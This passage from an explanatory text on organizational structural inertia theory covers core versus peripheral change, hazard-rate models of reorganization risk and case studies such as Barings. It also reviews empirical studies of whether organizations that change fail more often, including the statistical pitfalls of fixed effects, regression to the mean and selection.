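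A new textbook scores close to zero on this measure, while a vocational curriculum scores high because it affects hiring, admissions, budgets, timetables and buildings. Being "core" is therefore a matter of degree. A researcher can estimate the score before knowing whether the organization survived, by finding out whose rules each unit has to follow.

Defining a core change as one that triggers many others has two drawbacks. The definition is hard to apply, because few researchers can obtain a full map of an organization's internal rules, least of all for firms that closed decades ago. It also makes Hannan and Freeman's claim that core changes force peripheral ones true by definition, so that claim no longer needs evidence. The claim that core changes are dangerous can still be tested.

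### Asking what audiences expect

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* proposes that a change is core when it challenges a well-established identity. An identity here is a set of features that an organization's audience takes for granted. The audience includes the customers, investors, employees and regulators who judge the organization and supply its resources.

Hannan and colleagues argue that products, senior leaders, legal ownership and production processes often change without harming an organization's identity. This departs from the 1984 list, which treats core technology as core in every organization. They expect employees to care more about the terms of their employment, so a change in the founders' employment blueprint may be a core change even if customers never notice it.

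Audiences differ in what they take for granted. American beer drinkers who value microbreweries expect certain ingredients, but also independence from the large industrial producers. If a big company buys a microbrewery and leaves the recipe, staff and equipment alone, few further changes follow inside the brewery, but its drinkers may feel deceived. A new accounting system, by contrast, can force every department to change its routines without any customer noticing.

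A change can therefore be core by one of the two criteria and peripheral by the other. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) similarly models the effect of a change on the mortality hazard as growing with both the architectural and the cultural significance of the change.

Explanations based on expectations can also be circular. If a researcher infers from an angry reaction that a change violated expectations, that reaction can't also be evidence that such violations cause anger. The researcher needs a record of expectations from before the change, such as a survey, industry rules or the promises the firm made to recruits.

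### When software approves the loans

A bank whose branch managers decide on small-business loans might bring in software to make those decisions. Whether this changes the bank's form of authority depends on who could commit the bank's money before and after the change.

In the mildest version, the software calculates a risk score and the manager still decides. The manager can read the file, disagree with the score and approve the loan anyway, and is accountable for loans that go bad. The bank needs some training and a new form, but its lines of authority don't change.

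If instead managers can't overrule the software's decisions, adopting it is a core change by either criterion. Power over lending moves from the branches to whoever sets the software's rules, perhaps a risk department at headquarters. Hannan and colleagues count both the form of authority and the rules about which unit has authority over which as parts of the architecture, and here both change. Many other changes are likely to follow. The bank can't fairly tie a manager's bonus to loans the manager didn't choose, and it needs a new way to handle appeals. Borrowers who came because a manager knew their business may also feel that the bank has broken an understanding with them.

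Removing the human decision does not always have this effect. In another bank, managers may have had no discretion to begin with. They added up points on a scorecard written by a credit committee and approved everyone above a fixed total. If software adds up the same points, and the committee can still change the scorecard, suspend it and answer for it, the committee keeps its authority. The bank has automated a clerical task, even though no person approves each loan. But if the bank replaces the scorecard with a model whose criteria the committee neither chose nor understands, the committee loses much of its authority, even if it keeps its place on the organization chart.

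Authority can also shift from managers to software while managers still sign off every decision. A manager who has to sign off 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. That may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, but not to judge a business. Mixing some clearly bad recommendations in with the rest would show whether managers stop them, and whether they are worse off for doing so. This is a better test than counting how often managers overrule the software, because they may agree with it for good reasons.

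Under the 1984 list, the software can be a core change even if it is called a tool. Judging credit risk is arguably a bank's core technology, and software that makes managers' skills obsolete changes that technology even if managers still make the final decision. Under the criterion of audience expectations, however, this would be a minor change unless customers or employees had taken the old method for granted.

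Banks may also make the shift gradually. A lender might let software approve loans of up to $5,000 on its own, then raise the limit every year until it reaches $50,000. No single step triggers many other changes or surprises anyone, so there is no obvious date on which the lender's form of authority changed, and the simple event-history model needs one. For a lender like this, researchers could instead record the share of each year's lending that no manager had the power to stop.

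## Why would change itself raise the risk of failure?

A lender that moves its loan decisions from managers to software may eventually lend better, but it could fail during the change. Staff have to learn new tasks while still doing the old ones, and borrowers may get late or contradictory answers. The second half of Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory deals with this danger. The table continues the paraphrased list of their assumptions and theorems.

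| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| Assumption 6 | Attempting to reorganize makes performance less reliable. |
| Theorem 4 | Attempts at reorganization raise death rates. |
| Assumption 7 | Death rates decrease with size. |
| Assumption 8 | Reorganizing the structure brings back the liability of newness. |
| Assumption 9 | The death rate rises the longer a reorganization lasts. |
| Assumption 10 | Complexity makes reorganizations last longer. |
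| Theorem 5 | Complexity raises the risk of death from reorganization. |

Theorem 4 follows from Assumption 6 and the earlier premise that selection favors reliable organizations. Theorem 5 follows from Assumptions 9 and 10. Neither theorem requires the new structure to be worse than the old one.

The theory leaves open whether large or small organizations run the greater risk. Large organizations resist change more, but they also have more money to survive on if a change goes badly. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, a study of American carmakers, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll expected changing market position to be more dangerous for large firms because they have more routines to alter.

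### Old structure, reorganization, new structure, death

Hannan and Freeman drew the process as a diagram with four states. An organization starts with its old structure, may enter a period of reorganization, and may come out with a new structure. It can die in any of these three states, and death is the fourth. Each move between states has its own rate.

Suppose that organizations in the middle of a reorganization complete it at a rate of 0.5 a year and fail at a rate of 0.1 a year. (The figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented.) If both rates stay constant, the chance of reaching the new structure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the work goes half as fast, the chance drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1), or about 71%. More organizations fail in the slower case only because they spend longer in a dangerous state.

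Assumption 9 adds that the state itself becomes more dangerous with time. Customers may forgive a month of late deliveries but not a year of them, and reserves run down. A Gompertz curve, in which the hazard grows by a constant percentage, is a simple way to write this. With s for the years since the reorganization began, let the hazard be

r(s) = 0.05 × exp(0.4s)

The risk of failing is then about 14% within the first two years and about 39% within four. With a constant hazard of 0.05, the four-year risk would be 18%.

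The diagram also shows why a low rate of change is hard to interpret. A population may contain few transformed organizations because few attempted the change, or because many attempted it and failed in the process. Someone who sees only which organizations have the old structure, which have the new one and which have closed can't tell the two cases apart.

### Resetting the clock

Under Assumption 8, the liability of newness returns after a reorganization, which Hannan and Freeman compared to setting the organization's clock back toward zero.

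A Makeham curve describes a hazard that starts high and falls toward a floor:

r(t) = a + b × exp(−ct)

Here a is the hazard that does not fade with age, b is the extra hazard at birth, and c is the rate at which that extra hazard fades. With a = 0.02, b = 0.18 and c = 0.3, a new organization faces a hazard of 0.20 a year, which falls to about 0.029 by age 10. If the organization then changes its structure and the change fully resets the clock, the hazard returns to 0.20, minus any reduction in a from the new structure.

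Suppose the new structure is a good one and halves a to 0.01. The hazard starts at 0.19 and takes about nine and a half years to fall below what it would have been without the change. By then, many organizations that made the change would have failed, more than if they had kept the old structure.

The chance of surviving s years after the change is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over those years. For an organization that keeps its old structure,

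H = 0.02s + 0.6 × exp(−3) × (1 − exp(−0.3s))

and for one that changes,

H = 0.01s + 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.3s))

The 0.6 is b/c, and the exp(−3) reflects the ten years over which the old organization's extra hazard has already faded. The odds of survival are equal when the two expressions are equal, which simplifies to

0.01s = 0.57 × (1 − exp(−0.3s))

After a few decades the bracket is nearly 1, so s is about 57 years. By then only 31% of each group is still alive. Five years after the change, 88% of the organizations that kept the old structure are alive, compared with 60% of those that changed.

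Now suppose that the old structure no longer suits the environment, which has raised a to 0.10, and that the change would bring it back to 0.02. The left-hand side becomes 0.08s, and the two groups break even after about six years. The reset adds as much risk as before, but the groups break even sooner because keeping the old structure has become much riskier.

These results depend heavily on how complete the reset is. If the change brings back only half of b, the break-even point falls from 57 years to 27. The example also treats the reorganization as instantaneous. If it instead takes two years and carries the Gompertz hazard from the earlier example, the break-even point rises to about 70 years.

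A more basic weakness is that Assumption 8 depends on the liability of newness, which often disappears when researchers control for size. If the hazard does not fall with age, b is close to zero and resetting the clock does no harm; if the hazard rises with age, a reset might even help. Theorem 4 would still hold, since it rests on the disruption during the reorganization rather than on what follows, but the long period of raised risk after a change in the example would disappear.

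### Process effects and content effects

In 1995 William Barnett and Glenn Carroll proposed that researchers separate two effects of a change. The process effect comes from going through the change, whatever it leads to. The content effect comes from having the new structure instead of the old one. In the example, the return of b is a process effect and the reduction in a is a content effect.

Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, expect process effects to be negative because an organization must divert resources from its operations, learn new routines and build relations with new partners. Content effects can be positive or negative, depending on the luck and skill of the people who choose and carry out the change.

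Researchers can separate the effect of a new structure from the effect of changing to it by including organizations founded with that structure, which never went through the change. Suppose that, among organizations of the same age and size, the hazard of failure is 0.05 for those with the old structure, 0.03 for those founded with the new one, and 0.06 for those that converted. The new structure multiplies the hazard by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, and the conversion multiplies it by 0.06/0.03, or 2. Comparing only the converted organizations with the unchanged ones would give a multiplier of 1.2 and hide both effects. This method assumes that the new structure suits a converted organization as well as it suits one founded with it, which may not be true of a firm with old equipment and old customers.

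Whether change helps an organization survive can also depend on the period considered, because the two effects can lower its chances early on and raise them later. When the change in the earlier example halves a, the average remaining life rises from 49 to 56 years, but the median falls from 33 years to 11. A few organizations live very long and raise the average, while most die sooner than they would have without the change. If the change lowers a only to 0.015, the average also falls, to about 38 years, but beyond 114 years an organization that changed is still more likely to be alive than one that did not.

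Haveman and colleagues argue that sudden shifts in the environment make a positive content effect more likely, because organizations that stay as they are face serious harm. They studied Californian hospitals and savings and loan associations, lenders that had mostly financed homes. In the early 1980s, new laws exposed hospitals to price competition and let the lenders put up to 45% of their assets into consumer loans, so organizations could no longer rely on being well suited to the old rules.

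But a shock that gives leaders good reason to change also makes it harder for them to know which new structure to choose. When the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, two experts who had taken part in the proceedings wrote in 1983 that AT&T "has won by losing", since it kept the most attractive businesses. About eighteen months later, the same two reported that state regulators had unexpectedly blocked increases in local rates. This forced AT&T to pass long-distance revenue to the local companies, which now looked like the winners.

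### How one change forces others

The 1984 theory assumes that complexity prolongs reorganization and that longer reorganizations are more dangerous. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan and colleagues tried to derive both claims from the chain of further changes that one unit's new rules can set off.

Let φ be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly subject to its rules. At the lender, suppose that a lending office changes how it approves loans, and that the change may affect the branches and the payroll department, which pays the bonuses. The expected number of further changes depends on who has to follow whose rules:

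| Who sets rules for whom | Expected further changes | If φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The lending office sets rules for the branches and for payroll | 2φ | 1.00 |
| The lending office sets rules for the branches, and the branches for payroll | φ + φ² | 0.75 |
| The lending office sets rules for both, and the branches also for payroll | 2φ + φ² | 1.25 |

In the top row, the branches and payroll can adjust at the same time. In the middle row, payroll has to wait for the branches. In the bottom row, payroll may have to adjust twice, and the second demand may arrive while it is still dealing with the first.

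Hannan and colleagues define an organization's intricacy as the expected number of forced changes, averaged over all the units where a change could start. They define its viscosity as the average time a unit takes to make one adjustment. The expected total time spent reorganizing is intricacy times viscosity. For example, ten forced changes of two months each take 20 unit-months, though less calendar time may pass if several units adjust at once.

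Hannan and colleagues link reorganization to mortality in three further steps. Reorganizing units miss more opportunities because their members are busy with the change. Missed opportunities slow the growth of the organization's resources, and organizations with fewer resources have a higher mortality hazard. Hannan and colleagues conclude that the hazard rises throughout a reorganization, which turns Assumption 9 into a theorem. They also conclude that it rises more in organizations with greater intricacy and viscosity, which yields a version of Theorem 5.

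The theorem requires a reorganizing firm's resources to shrink, but the premises imply only that the firm gains them more slowly than it otherwise would, which makes this the weakest step in the derivation. In a booming market, a firm might reorganize for years and still grow richer, and its risk of failure should then fall. The premises support the comparison between a reorganizing firm and a similar firm that is not reorganizing better than they support the claim that any one firm's risk rises as it reorganizes.

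When General Motors, for example, adopted a decentralized structure in 1920, its plan did not settle which decisions the divisions would make and which the company would coordinate. Changes in product policy, coordination and finance followed over the next few years. How much a change harms a firm depends partly on what its rivals are doing in the meantime. Alfred Sloan, who later ran General Motors, wrote that things would have turned out differently if competitors such as Ford had not made large mistakes of their own. Hannan and colleagues add that the car market was expanding so fast that the main competitors were probably all suffering from reorganization at once.

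The model also suggests why many studies find that the hazard jumps at the time of a change and then declines. This pattern looks like the reset clock, but it seems to contradict the claim that danger builds up during a reorganization. Researchers usually record the date of one visible change, such as a new product design, and observe neither the changes that follow nor the end of the reorganization. If the recorded change came near the end, they would miss most of the rise. The decline might also appear because the weakest organizations die first, so researchers can't use it to decide between the two accounts. They would need to know when each reorganization began and ended.

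### Why leaders begin changes that go badly

*The fog of change*, by Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, offers an explanation for why competent leaders would keep reorganizing if it is so dangerous. The paper adds opacity and cultural resistance to the cascade model.

A unit is opaque to another unit when the second cannot see whose work the first constrains. Head office may know that billing depends on the sales department without knowing that the warehouse depends on billing. It will then expect fewer further changes than occur. It can't prepare for the ones it has missed, so they surface midway through the reorganization and take longer to deal with. Some rules are hard for anyone to foresee because they apply only under conditions that have not arisen for years, and people have forgotten them.

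Xerox had strong profits and a high share price when it reorganized billing and sales at the same time in 1999. It merged 36 billing centers into three and moved a sales staff of 15,000 from regional units to units based on customers' industries. Billing errors multiplied, and salespeople spent their time sorting them out instead of meeting their new customers. Within 18 months, the chief executive was forced out over the company's losses.

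Culture can slow change further. Members may regard some arrangements as wrong even though the official rules permit them. When managers at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's proposed relaxing a limit on the ratio of highest to lowest pay, many members opposed it on principle. Members may also present such opposition as technical objections, and leaders then spend months answering the wrong complaint. Leaders also need the cooperation of these same members to work out the details of the change.

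In symbols, let I be the expected number of forced changes, P the number of those that the unit starting the change fails to foresee, and A the share of officially allowed arrangements that the culture rules out. Let θ be the time that a foreseen and uncontroversial adjustment takes, u the extra time if nobody foresaw it, v the extra time if it meets cultural opposition, and w any further time if both happen together. The expected total time is

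θI + uP + (vI + wP)A

Suppose that I = 10, P = 4 and A = 0.3, and that θ, u, v and w are 1, 2, 3 and 1 months. The total disruption is 10 + 8 + (30 + 4) × 0.3, or about 28 unit-months. Leaders who foresee six adjustments and no opposition would expect only 6 unit-months. The change might be worth 6 unit-months of disruption but not 28, so reasonable leaders who underestimate the disruption will start it.

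### The collapse of Barings

*The fog of change* illustrates the theory with Barings, a British merchant bank founded in 1762. It went bankrupt in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than the bank's capital. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll ask how the losses could have gone unnoticed for so long.

In 1984 Barings bought a small stockbroking business, expecting deregulation to allow merchant banks to trade securities. The business, later called Baring Securities, did much of its work in Japan. Most other banks tried to integrate their new brokers, but Barings gave its brokers separate offices and management, and let the staff share half of the business's profits. This avoided daily conflict between bankers and brokers, and before the crash of October 1987 the brokers were earning over two-thirds of the bank's profits.

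The market fell in 1990 and the brokers' losses grew. An internal study found no budgets and no effective control system. In 1992 the bank decided to merge the two businesses within three years. The founder of Baring Securities and other senior people resigned within months. Under a new structure introduced in 1993, traders reported to both a local manager and the head of their product group. But the accounting, treasury and risk systems needed updating before the new controls could work, and apparently nobody drew up a complete organization chart. Meanwhile the bank kept pressing for new business.

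Leeson worked in the middle of this reorganization. He settled his own trades, which securities firms do not normally allow, and for much of the time it was unclear which product manager supervised him. Colleagues whose bonuses depended on his apparent profits helped him obtain more capital. When the market moved against him, he made larger and larger bets. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister blamed confused reporting lines after the reorganization, among other failures of control.

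In the theory's terms, Barings was opaque to its own leaders. The head of its banking group later said they had assumed the bank's controls could be installed quickly at the securities business. Culture mattered too, because the bank had traditionally relied on informal control among people of similar social background, which did not work with the brokers. The bankers also resented the brokers' pay.

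The case makes the mechanism believable, but it has two weaknesses as evidence that reorganization caused the bank's collapse. First, the internal study had found the controls missing before the merger began, so a trader like Leeson might have ruined Barings without any reorganization. Second, the reorganization has no clear start date. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll consider both 1986 and 1990, and prefer 1986 because they regard the brokers' independence as a conflict that the bank would eventually have to resolve. That choice makes the reorganization last nearly a decade, and a period that long could easily include failures that the reorganization did not cause.

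### Does practice make change safer?

People who reorganize often may get better at it. Each reorganization shows them some of the hidden links between units, so the next one should bring fewer surprises. Staff learn to keep deliveries going during the upheaval, and a workforce used to change may object to it less. In the cascade model, practice would lower opacity, viscosity and cultural resistance, making later changes shorter and less dangerous.

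The idea of a reset clock gives this view some support. Larsen and Lomi point out that if a major change wipes out established rules and routines, it also removes a main source of inertia, making the organization easier to change again. In *Resetting The Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett similarly argue that change can be both disruptive and adaptive, and that the forces that make organizations inert also make them more malleable over time.

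However, frequent change is weak evidence that an organization is good at changing. Dobrev and colleagues describe a widely held view that experience with one kind of change makes an organization more likely to attempt the same kind again and less likely to try others. At the extreme, it falls into a competency trap, in which it keeps doing what it knows how to do even when that no longer fits. They expected the problem to be worst in stable markets, where experienced organizations would keep changing when they would do better not to.

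To test the opposing view, a researcher would have to check whether an organization's third change raises its risk of failure less than its first did. A simple comparison would be misleading, because two factors can make later changes look safer even if the organization has learned nothing.

Timing is one of them. With the Makeham figures above, a full reset at age 10 raises the hazard by about 0.17. If the organization changes again a year later and a is still 0.02, its hazard has fallen only to 0.153, so a second reset raises it by less than 0.05. The second jump is smaller only because the organization had not yet recovered from the first. Researchers should compare changes that come the same length of time after the previous one.

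Selection can have the same result. Suppose that 100 sturdy and 100 fragile organizations all go through a change, which kills 10% of the sturdy ones and 40% of the fragile ones, or 25% overall. Of the 150 survivors, 90 are sturdy. If all 150 change again at the same risks, 33 die, which is 22%. The second change looks safer only because a smaller share of the organizations are fragile.

An organization can die only once, so nobody can observe how its risk of death from change declines with practice. But researchers can time its reorganizations and count the late deliveries or lost customers during each one. If the durations and counts fall from one change to the next in the same organization, and the changes are of similar scope, practice is the more likely explanation. A firm that has moved its factories five times might handle a sixth move well but still have no experience of merging with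 a rival, so researchers should count its experience with each kind of change separately.

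## Do organizations that change fail more often?

Theorem 4 predicts that attempts to reorganize raise death rates. Researchers have tested this against the records of newspapers, carmakers, airlines, lenders, wineries and many other organizations. Some found that change made failure more likely, some found no effect, and some found that change helped organizations survive. The first test, on voluntary organizations in Toronto, produced all three results for different kinds of change.

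### Newspapers and carmakers

*Resetting The Clock* covers 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its hazard of failure rose immediately and then declined over time. The effect also depended on the newspaper's age when it changed. The reset-clock model predicts the rise and decline, but the same pattern could appear if newspapers tend to change when they are already losing readers.

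Dobrev and colleagues studied American carmakers from 1885 to 1981. Their data cover 2,197 firms, many small and short-lived, and include 2,051 failures. A firm failed if it disbanded or left the industry. For each year, they noted the range of engine power across a firm's models. They counted the firm as changing its market position if the midpoint of that range had moved since the year before.

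On average, changing position made no clear difference. The estimated hazard was about 12% lower for firms that changed, which could be due to chance. Dobrev and colleagues then let the effect vary with the firm's size and with the width of its engine range. With S for the number of cars produced a year and W for the width in horsepower, their estimates imply that a change multiplies the hazard by

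exp(−0.33 + 0.22 ln S − 0.014 (ln S)² − 0.008W)

For a firm whose engines all have the same power (W = 0), the multiplier is about 0.7 at one car a year, 1.5 at 100 cars, 1.7 at 2,600 and 1.4 at 100,000. It drops below 1 above roughly a million cars. Dobrev and colleagues had predicted this rise and fall, because they expected the danger to grow with size except among the very largest firms, which can absorb the damage. They also expected firms with varied products to cope better, because these firms have practice moving resources between markets. By their estimate, a range of 67 horsepower brings even the highest multiplier down to 1.

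This is the most detailed support for the theory, but its measure of change is weak. Hannan and Freeman had rare, deep transformations in mind, whereas firms changed position in 52% of the yearly records, and many of these changes were probably ordinary model updates. Such frequent change also makes it hard to tell whether the risk of failure falls as time passes after a change. Dobrev and colleagues found no clear effect of the time since a firm's last change, but few firms went long without one.

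### Airlines, lenders and wineries

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985, during which 62 failed. Until October 1978, a federal board controlled fares and decided which airlines could enter or leave the industry. The study examined whether failure was related to four changes of strategy, which were widening or narrowing the mix of passengers, mail, parcels and freight an airline carried, and diversifying into other businesses or selling them off. None of the four had a significant effect on failure. Kelly and Amburgey suggested that airlines with experience of change may develop routines for handling it.

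However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. For selling off businesses, which happened only ten times, the estimated hazard doubles with each unit of the change measure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about a third to a sixfold increase.

The study also used a running count of each airline's changes, so a change made fifteen years earlier counted as much as one made the month before. If the risk of failure jumps after a change and then fades, as it did among Finnish newspapers, a running count would miss much of the jump, so the two studies may be compatible.

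Heather Haveman's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992) is harder to reconcile with the theory. Haveman studied California savings and loan associations around the time deregulation let them enter new markets. Most types of change improved financial performance, and three types lowered the risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey had cited an unpublished 1990 draft with the same title for nearly the opposite result, that three core changes raised the risk of failure and five had no effect. Either the estimates changed before publication or Kelly and Amburgey misreported their direction.

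*The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) also lists several studies that found a short-term benefit instead of a harm, including a 1991 study of Californian wineries by Jacques Delacroix and Anand Swaminathan.

### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because these studies examined different changes. Beck and colleagues' list of contrary results includes Carroll and Teo's 1996 study of technical innovation among American carmakers, while Dobrev and colleagues found harm from changes of market position in the same industry. Researchers may also classify the same change differently. In the Toronto study, replacing the chief executive counted as a peripheral change, but Beck and colleagues call it a core change.

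The environment also matters. The savings and loan associations had depended on the gap between the interest they paid savers and the interest they earned on home loans. Deregulation made that gap unreliable, so an association that kept its old business was also in danger. Deregulation seems to have put less pressure on airlines to change their strategies. Kelly and Amburgey found that the airlines' failure rate did not rise after 1978, and that airlines became less likely to diversify or sell off businesses. Haveman and colleagues, by contrast, found that new regulations prompted Californian hospitals and lenders to change both their markets and their chief executives. They concluded that regulatory shocks differ too much for one general theory to cover them.

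Change may also be safer when it builds on what an organization can already do, which was part of Haveman's argument in 1992. A home lender that starts making consumer loans already has experience judging whether borrowers will repay, while an airline that buys a hotel chain has much more to learn.

Finally, most comparisons of changed and unchanged organizations mix process effects with content effects, so equally disruptive changes can look harmful in one industry and safe in another. Dobrev and colleagues partly avoided this by controlling for each carmaker's new position, so their estimates come closer to a pure process effect. Haveman's lenders may have suffered the same kind of disruption but gained more from their new markets.

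### Firms that change differ beforehand

These explanations assume that each study measured the effect of change correctly. Beck and colleagues doubt this, because firms that change are often different from other firms beforehand. They illustrate the problem with two firms (the numbers here are invented). Over a ten-year period, firm A initially performs at a level of 10, while firm B performs at 4 throughout. Successful firms are more likely to expand, so only A expands, after the fifth year. The expansion lowers A's performance to 9.

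A standard analysis compares all the years before or without a change with all the years after one. The first group has ten years at 4 and five years at 10, which average 6, and the second has five years at 9. The change seems to have raised performance by 3, although performance actually fell from 10 to 9. If weak firms were the ones that changed, the same analysis would make harmless changes look dangerous.

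A fixed-effects model solves this problem by comparing each firm with itself. Let Yᵢₜ be the performance of firm i in year t, and let Xᵢₜ switch from 0 to 1 when the firm changes. The model is

Yᵢₜ = βXᵢₜ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

where αᵢ stands for everything about the firm that stays constant, such as a good location, and εᵢₜ for chance. Subtracting each firm's own average from both sides removes αᵢ:

Yᵢₜ − Ȳᵢ = β(Xᵢₜ − X̄ᵢ) + (εᵢₜ − ε̄ᵢ)

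The researcher no longer needs to know what made firm A better than firm B. In the example, β is 9 − 10, or −1, which is correct.

Beck and colleagues tried both methods on about 1,360 firms founded in and around Munich in 1985 and 1986. In 1990, the founders reported how many people their firms had employed each year and when they had made any of five changes. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on yearly employment growth, where 0.1 is roughly ten percentage points.

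| Change | Standard estimate | Fixed-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger premises | +0.102 | −0.019 |
| More equity | +0.083 | −0.010 |
| New legal form | +0.056 | 0.000 |
| New location | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| New chief executive | −0.002 | −0.107 |

Under the standard method, the first four changes clearly help growth and a new chief executive makes no difference. Under the fixed-effects method, none of the first four has a significant effect, and a new chief executive cuts growth sharply. Beck and colleagues regard the first four changes as peripheral, so in their view the fixed-effects results fit the 1984 theory almost perfectly.

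The fit is less impressive if a new chief executive counts as a peripheral change, as it did in Toronto. Also, 96% of these firms started with fewer than ten employees. Replacing the head of such a firm often means the founder leaves, which is a bigger upheaval than a new chief executive at a large company. The analysis also needed at least three years of employment figures for each firm, so it left out firms that closed very early.

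The bias in the chief executive result was also in an unexpected direction. Poorly performing firms were more likely to replace their chief executives, which should have made the standard estimate look too bad, but it looked too good. Beck and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody can guess the direction of the bias in advance.

### Regression toward the mean

A fixed-effects model removes only constant differences between firms, but firms often change in response to an unusually good or bad year. Suppose a radio station's audience share averages 5%, and luck adds or subtracts one percentage point each year. After a bad year at 4%, the station switches from country music to rock, which lowers its expected share for the next year from 5% to 4.5%. Its managers see a gain of half a point and credit the new format, although the share would on average have returned to 5% without it.

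This return to the usual level after an extreme result is called regression toward the mean. It makes changes that follow bad years look better than they are, and changes that follow good years look worse. It could also distort the Munich estimates, because a firm that moved to larger premises after a year of exceptional growth would probably have grown more slowly afterward anyway.

One remedy is to compare the station with others that also fell to 4% in the same year but kept their format. They return to 5% on average, so the comparison shows the loss of half a point. Greve (1999), in *The effect of core change on performance*, addressed the problem statistically, using data on American radio stations from 1984 to 1992. Greve estimated how likely each station was to change its format and included that probability in the model of its performance. Changing format still reduced a station's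 market share, as inertia theory predicts. This is some of the best evidence that change is disruptive, although a station can lose listeners without closing.

### Why deaths are harder to study

Most research on inertia is about deaths, and fixed-effects models don't work for deaths. A firm can grow at different rates in different years, but it can die only once. It also has to be alive to change, so if a firm both changes and dies, the death always comes later.

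Suppose that a firm spends n₀ years with its old structure and n₁ years with its new one, and dies in the last of them. The fixed-effects method for yes-or-no outcomes takes it as given that the firm died once, and asks how likely the death was to fall in that particular year. If the change multiplies the odds of death by exp(β), the probability is

exp(β) / (n₀ + n₁ exp(β))

This expression keeps growing as β grows, so the best-fitting β is infinite. The same is true of every other firm that changed and later died. Firms that are still alive or died unchanged add no information about β, so the method would make change look infinitely dangerous even if it were harmless.

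Standard models of the Munich firms' death rates suggest that all five changes, including a new chief executive, helped firms survive. Beck and colleagues think these results are probably biased in the same way as the standard growth estimates, but they had no equally good way to correct them. Researchers can assume that hidden differences between firms follow a particular statistical distribution, or model change and death together, but both approaches depend on assumptions that the data can't test.

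Dobrev and colleagues tried a correction similar to Greve's. They used their model of which carmakers changed position to adjust their model of failure, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the correction can only account for differences that the first model predicts. For example, a carmaker's owner may have known that a big customer was about to leave, which data on engine sizes would not show.

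A change that firms did not choose would provide a better test. Suppose one state required its banks to move lending decisions from branches to headquarters, while a similar state did not. Troubled and healthy banks in the first state would have to change at the same time, and researchers could compare failures in the two states. The result would apply best to forced changes, which may go worse than changes that leaders choose and prepare for.

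### Does one change lead to another?

Several studies have found that one change makes another more likely, which matters if change is dangerous. The airlines were more likely to make a given type of strategic change if they had made that type before, and usually less likely if they had made other types. The Finnish newspapers also became more likely to repeat a change immediately after making it, but this tendency faded with time. According to Dobrev and colleagues, a carmaker with 17 earlier changes of position was about twice as likely to change again as one with none, and more than four times as likely when the center of the market was not moving. *Patterns of competition*, a study of how a new music format spread among radio stations, found that stations were much more likely to adopt it if they had recently changed their format or owner.

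Organizations that have changed before are more likely to change again. The usual explanation is that they gain skill and confidence with each change, which researchers call repetitive momentum. But the same pattern can appear if some organizations are more prone to change than others. If 50 firms have a 10% chance of changing each year and another 50 have a 40% chance, whatever they have done before, then 5 of the first group and 20 of the second change in the first year. In the second year, 34% of those 25 firms change again, compared with 22% of the other 75. The rates differ because most of the 25 firms come from the group with the 40% chance, not because changing once made any firm more likely to change again.

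Beck and colleagues tested whether past changes make further change more likely, using four sets of records: the personnel rules of a German bank, the quality rules of a manufacturer, and two kinds of change at Viennese newspapers between 1918 and 1938. Past changes made further change more likely in all four sets under the standard models, and the effect was significant in two, but fixed-effects models showed a significant decrease in all four. Beck and colleagues concluded that each change improves a rule or an organization and leaves less to correct.

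That conclusion goes too far, because the fixed-effects method is itself biased here. It compares each newspaper only with itself. Suppose a newspaper changed its printer once in twenty years. The change came when the paper had no earlier changes, and no change followed in the years when it had one. Past change then appears to prevent further change, whether or not it does. In the records of how often the Viennese newspapers appeared each week, 38 papers made 61 changes, so at least 15 changed only once.

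The standard method therefore overstates momentum, while the fixed-effects method hides it. Nobody can tell from these results whether one reorganization makes a firm more likely to reorganize again.

### Inert firms in Taiwan

Comparing organizations that change with those that don't can also hide large differences within the second group. Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *A classification of structural inertia*, began with 1,979 firms listed on the Taiwanese stock exchange between 2000 and 2011. They classed a firm as inert if its mix of products and its share of foreign sales both changed more slowly than its industry's average. Of the 755 inert firms, 238 failed, meaning the exchange restricted, suspended or ended trading in their shares because of financial distress.

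Schwarz and colleagues then sorted the inert firms into four types according to their spare resources and the maturity of their industry:

- Firms with restricted inertia lacked the resources to change, and 41.2% of them failed.
- Firms with habitual inertia kept their structure because of established routines, and 30.2% failed.
- Firms with coincidental inertia stayed as they were in reaction to sudden uncertainty, and 27.0% failed.
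- Firms with purposive inertia had ample resources and kept their structure deliberately, and 11.5% failed.

After controls for size, age, past performance and other factors, firms with restricted inertia had about three times the failure hazard of firms with purposive inertia, and the other two types had nearly twice.

The labels describe motives, which the study did not observe. It measured spare resources partly by comparing a firm's equity with its debt and its current assets with its current liabilities. A firm with low ratios is already closer to financial distress, which is the outcome the study was designed to predict. The results show that inert firms with weak finances fail more often, but they provide little evidence about why a firm stayed the same.

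Schwarz and colleagues also found that the differences between types shrank from 2003 to 2005, when the SARS epidemic hit the Taiwanese economy. Ten of the twelve failures among firms with purposive inertia came in those three years. With so few failures, the narrowing could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that ample resources protect an inert firm less well in a severe shock.

The study compares the inert firms only with one another, not with the other 1,224 firms in the sample, so it can't show whether changing would have been safer. It does suggest that comparisons between changing firms and "inert" ones could give very different results depending on how many of the inert firms were too poor to change.

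### Weighing the studies

The table lists the studies that compare organizations before and after a change, or with others that did not change.

| Study | Organizations | Type of change | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Resetting The Clock* | 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years | Several types | Hazard model | Failure hazard rises at once, then declines |
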